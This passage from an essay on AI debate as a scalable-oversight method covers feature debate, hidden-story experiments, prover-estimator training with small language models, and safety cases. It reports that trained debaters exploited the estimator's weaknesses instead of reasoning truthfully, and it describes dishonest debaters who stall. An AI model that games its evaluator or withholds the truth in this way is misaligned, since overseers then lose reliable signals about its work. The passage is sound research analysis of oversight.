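In a single round, one debater reveals a head and the other reveals the tail, which leaves the judge at 50%. The best answer for both debaters is then 50%, although the truth is yes. A second round fixes this, because the debater who wants a yes can reveal the other head. Two rounds are therefore enough to settle a question that depends on three coins, so Kovařík and Carey's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

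For other questions, every feature matters. If the question is whether an odd number of about a million coins show heads, the judge stays at 50% until the last coin is visible. The debater defending the wrong answer can stall by revealing irrelevant facts, so the opponent has to reveal every coin alone.

A debate that splits claims, as in the prime-counting game, needs only about twenty steps. Alice states whether each half of the coins contains an odd or even number of heads. Debaters in a feature debate cannot make such claims because they can only reveal facts.

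### Are hidden-story debates feature debates?

A verified quotation works like a revealed feature: it is genuine, and the debater chooses only whether to show it. The judge could answer most questions by reading the story, so the judge lacks facts more than computing power.

The results also point this way, at least for model judges. In the study by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when it saw only quotations, which is almost a pure feature debate. In the self-play study, two consultants who never read each other's speeches did nearly as well as two debaters who could reply. One would expect this from Kovařík and Carey's proof, because the side with the right answer can reveal everything that matters without its opponent's help. An opponent is useful because it guarantees that one side has an incentive to reveal the truth. Extra rounds also made little difference in these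 studies, as one would expect if the decisive passages fitted into the first speech.

Feature debate fits the experiments less well when people judge. Its judge combines the facts perfectly, so nobody has to explain them. In the debate about Pashkov, the fictional spy, the judge changed sides only after a debater explained how the quotations fitted together. Other student judges missed even clear arguments.

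Kovařík and Carey's judge also draws no conclusion from what the debaters leave out. Its estimate depends only on the values of the revealed features, not on why the debaters chose to reveal them. A judge who thinks "her opponent would have quoted something better if it existed" makes the inference that the 2018 argument relies on. Michael and colleagues suspected that their student judges reasoned this way. If they are right, those debates contained part of the original mechanism.

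On balance, the claim holds for debates between language models with model judges, but only partly for the human debates. Researchers could test the two theories against each other by sorting questions according to how many separate passages a judge needs to see. Once those passages no longer fit into the speeches, a debate that only reveals facts should fail, while one that splits claims could still succeed. Some of the hard QuALITY questions are probably of this kind.

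### Splitting claims with language models

In the physics debates, people split the claims recursively. Guan and Hou, two researchers at Harvard, used trained language models instead, in what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They also used QuALITY. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a question was correct. The prover split claims and the estimator gave probabilities, much as in the published protocol, until a claim was simple enough or the debate reached its maximum depth. A stronger language model, called the "oracle", then ruled on that claim. The oracle was either GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, and it checked the claim several times and took a majority vote.

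The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations and updated the estimator in every iteration but the prover only in every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to a fairly stable opponent, as the theory requires. The estimator learned to lower its Brier score against the oracle's labels. The prover earned rewards for exposing bad estimates and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

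The design included two comparisons. In one, a single model answered the question directly. In the other, a challenger chose which subclaim to attack, as in the older form of recursive debate, with the same limits on depth and branching. The second comparison is well chosen because it changes little except whether someone has to state probabilities.

Guan and Hou report that the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information, instead of reasoning truthfully. Even before training, the estimator's scores varied widely in a run on 300 questions, and some scores that looked perfect came from cases where it had not given a valid probability.

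Guan and Hou conclude that lack of scale does not fully explain the failures, and that good incentives at equilibrium do not ensure that gradient-based training will find it. Lechner and colleagues make a similar point in theory, and it may well be right, but a model that sometimes fails to produce a number is poor evidence for it. Guan and Hou also attribute the failures to their players violating some of the theory's assumptions. The theorem does not apply when those assumptions fail, so these failures cannot refute it.

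The set-up also differs from the published protocol in two important ways. The estimator learned from the oracle's labels on individual subclaims, but debate is supposed to work when the judge can assess only the last claim. The oracle was also far more capable than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters. A more informative experiment would use such a judge, with debaters that can already split claims sensibly and estimate probabilities.

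### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by AISI's alignment team, argues that debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input would together solve outer alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of designing training so that the reward favours the behaviour developers want. According to Guan and Hou, the safety case suggests fine-tuning a language model through a debate process that meets the theory's requirements, but does not test such a system.

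Experiments that measure judge accuracy bear mostly on the first ingredient of the argument, because if honest debaters usually win, a reward for winning will usually favour honesty. But most debaters in these experiments had not been trained against the judge, so the training experiments are more relevant on this point.

Exploration guarantees are assurances that training has tried enough kinds of behaviour. Without them, a dishonest strategy might survive only because neither debater ever tried the reply that defeats it. An experiment with fixed debaters cannot test whether training would explore enough to find that reply.

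Judge accuracy on ordinary questions is also weak evidence about obfuscated arguments. In a forum comment, Irving said that AISI hoped to see more debates with human participants and to build datasets that test for obfuscation. To assess human input, researchers need evidence about the errors that judges share, which average accuracy may hide.

Even a successful debate method might not give people what they want. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael (2024), who worked on the student debates and the self-play study, questioned the idea that a truthful model is automatically aligned because people can ask it what to do. An overseer can check whether a system followed an instruction, but cannot see what the person giving it intended. That person may also be mistaken about what they want, and no one can ask a wiser version of them for feedback. Michael proposed experiments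 in which an AI helps people reflect on a request before they write it down. He acknowledged that it would be hard to tell such help from manipulation.

This objection is strongest for questions about someone's values. Whether a proof is correct or a program works does not depend on anyone's values, so a debate could still supply a useful reward for those tasks.

### Building for practice or for proof

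Researchers disagree about how much the gap between the theorem and the experiments matters. On one view, the free-form version of debate is the one developers would use, so experiments should measure whether it works. The 2018 paper gives this view some support by calling its complexity arguments analogies. Michael's talk assesses debate by whether it works in practice and does not discuss the complexity argument.

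His standard is "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise an AI and researchers check whether the non-experts become as accurate as experts. Success would be evidence that experts using the same method could supervise something more capable than themselves. Hidden stories are a convenient substitute, in which a judge who has not read the story acts as the non-expert and someone who has read it acts as the expert.

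The gaps listed in *Empirical Progress on Debate* are practical too. The 2024 Google DeepMind experiments found no benefit from debate on questions without a hidden text. Studies had improved the accuracy of the supervisor, but not yet that of the trained model, which was the goal. Models were still poor at debating and judging, and Michael expected debate to need as much human feedback and investment as developers already put into ordinary training on human ratings. It was also unclear how a judge's choice between two wrong answers could improve a model.

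Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In 2026, proposer-critic debate helped several weak judges on code and puzzles that they could see in full, and debate training made a model more accurate at competition maths. But Elasky and Nakasako's experiments made the problem of two wrong answers look worse. The progress came from experiments that drew little on the PSPACE argument, which is a point in favour of the practical approach.

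Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who developed the later protocols, want rules that can support a proof. Their prover-estimator guarantee requires stable arguments and a prover who knows how to answer the claims correctly. According to Irving, the second requirement matters because a mathematician can otherwise rewrite a problem so that plenty of independent evidence always exists. Such evidence would satisfy the theorem but be useless to a prover who could not work it out. Experimenters can learn what to look for from explicit requirements like these, but not from a win over a baseline.

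Irving, who now studies the alignment of superintelligent AI at Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that evidence from today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones. He gave an example from his time at DeepMind, where a team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they later trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided racism when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. When the interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better, Irving thought they probably would, but not reliably enough to depend on.

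Irving therefore wants researchers to model a future obstacle, either in mathematics or in a small experiment designed to contain it. A good result would show that one algorithm overcomes the obstacle and another fails, and AI companies could then try the better one at scale. The physics debates revealed one such obstacle, obfuscated arguments, which are easy to describe in theory. But he said in the interview that there is still no good solution to them, and that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting with superintelligent heuristics, that the oversight methods in use would work.

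A more practical researcher could object that a proof about debaters who follow a protocol is of little use if no one can train them to follow it. Brown-Cohen and Irving themselves consider the training set-up the biggest empirical question, and the one-billion-parameter test gave no reason for more confidence. The two approaches are still compatible, and an experiment designed around obfuscation would be valuable to both, whether its debates were free-form or recursive.

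Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic than either side. He and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an AI alignment conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected aligning superintelligent AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

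Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as methods, so no result on judge accuracy could refute it. Even if a protocol were proven to work under certain assumptions, companies would still need to implement it correctly, pay for it, and stop if those assumptions failed. If particular debate experiments fail, that does not establish his claim either, because researchers may find better protocols.

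Irving disagrees, but not because he is confident in what companies do now. He told 80,000 Hours that the companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that he knew of no strong argument that it would. He hopes that theory and targeted experiments can improve the odds, and wants more time for them. Asked when it would be right to slow AI development, he answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would put the date in the past.
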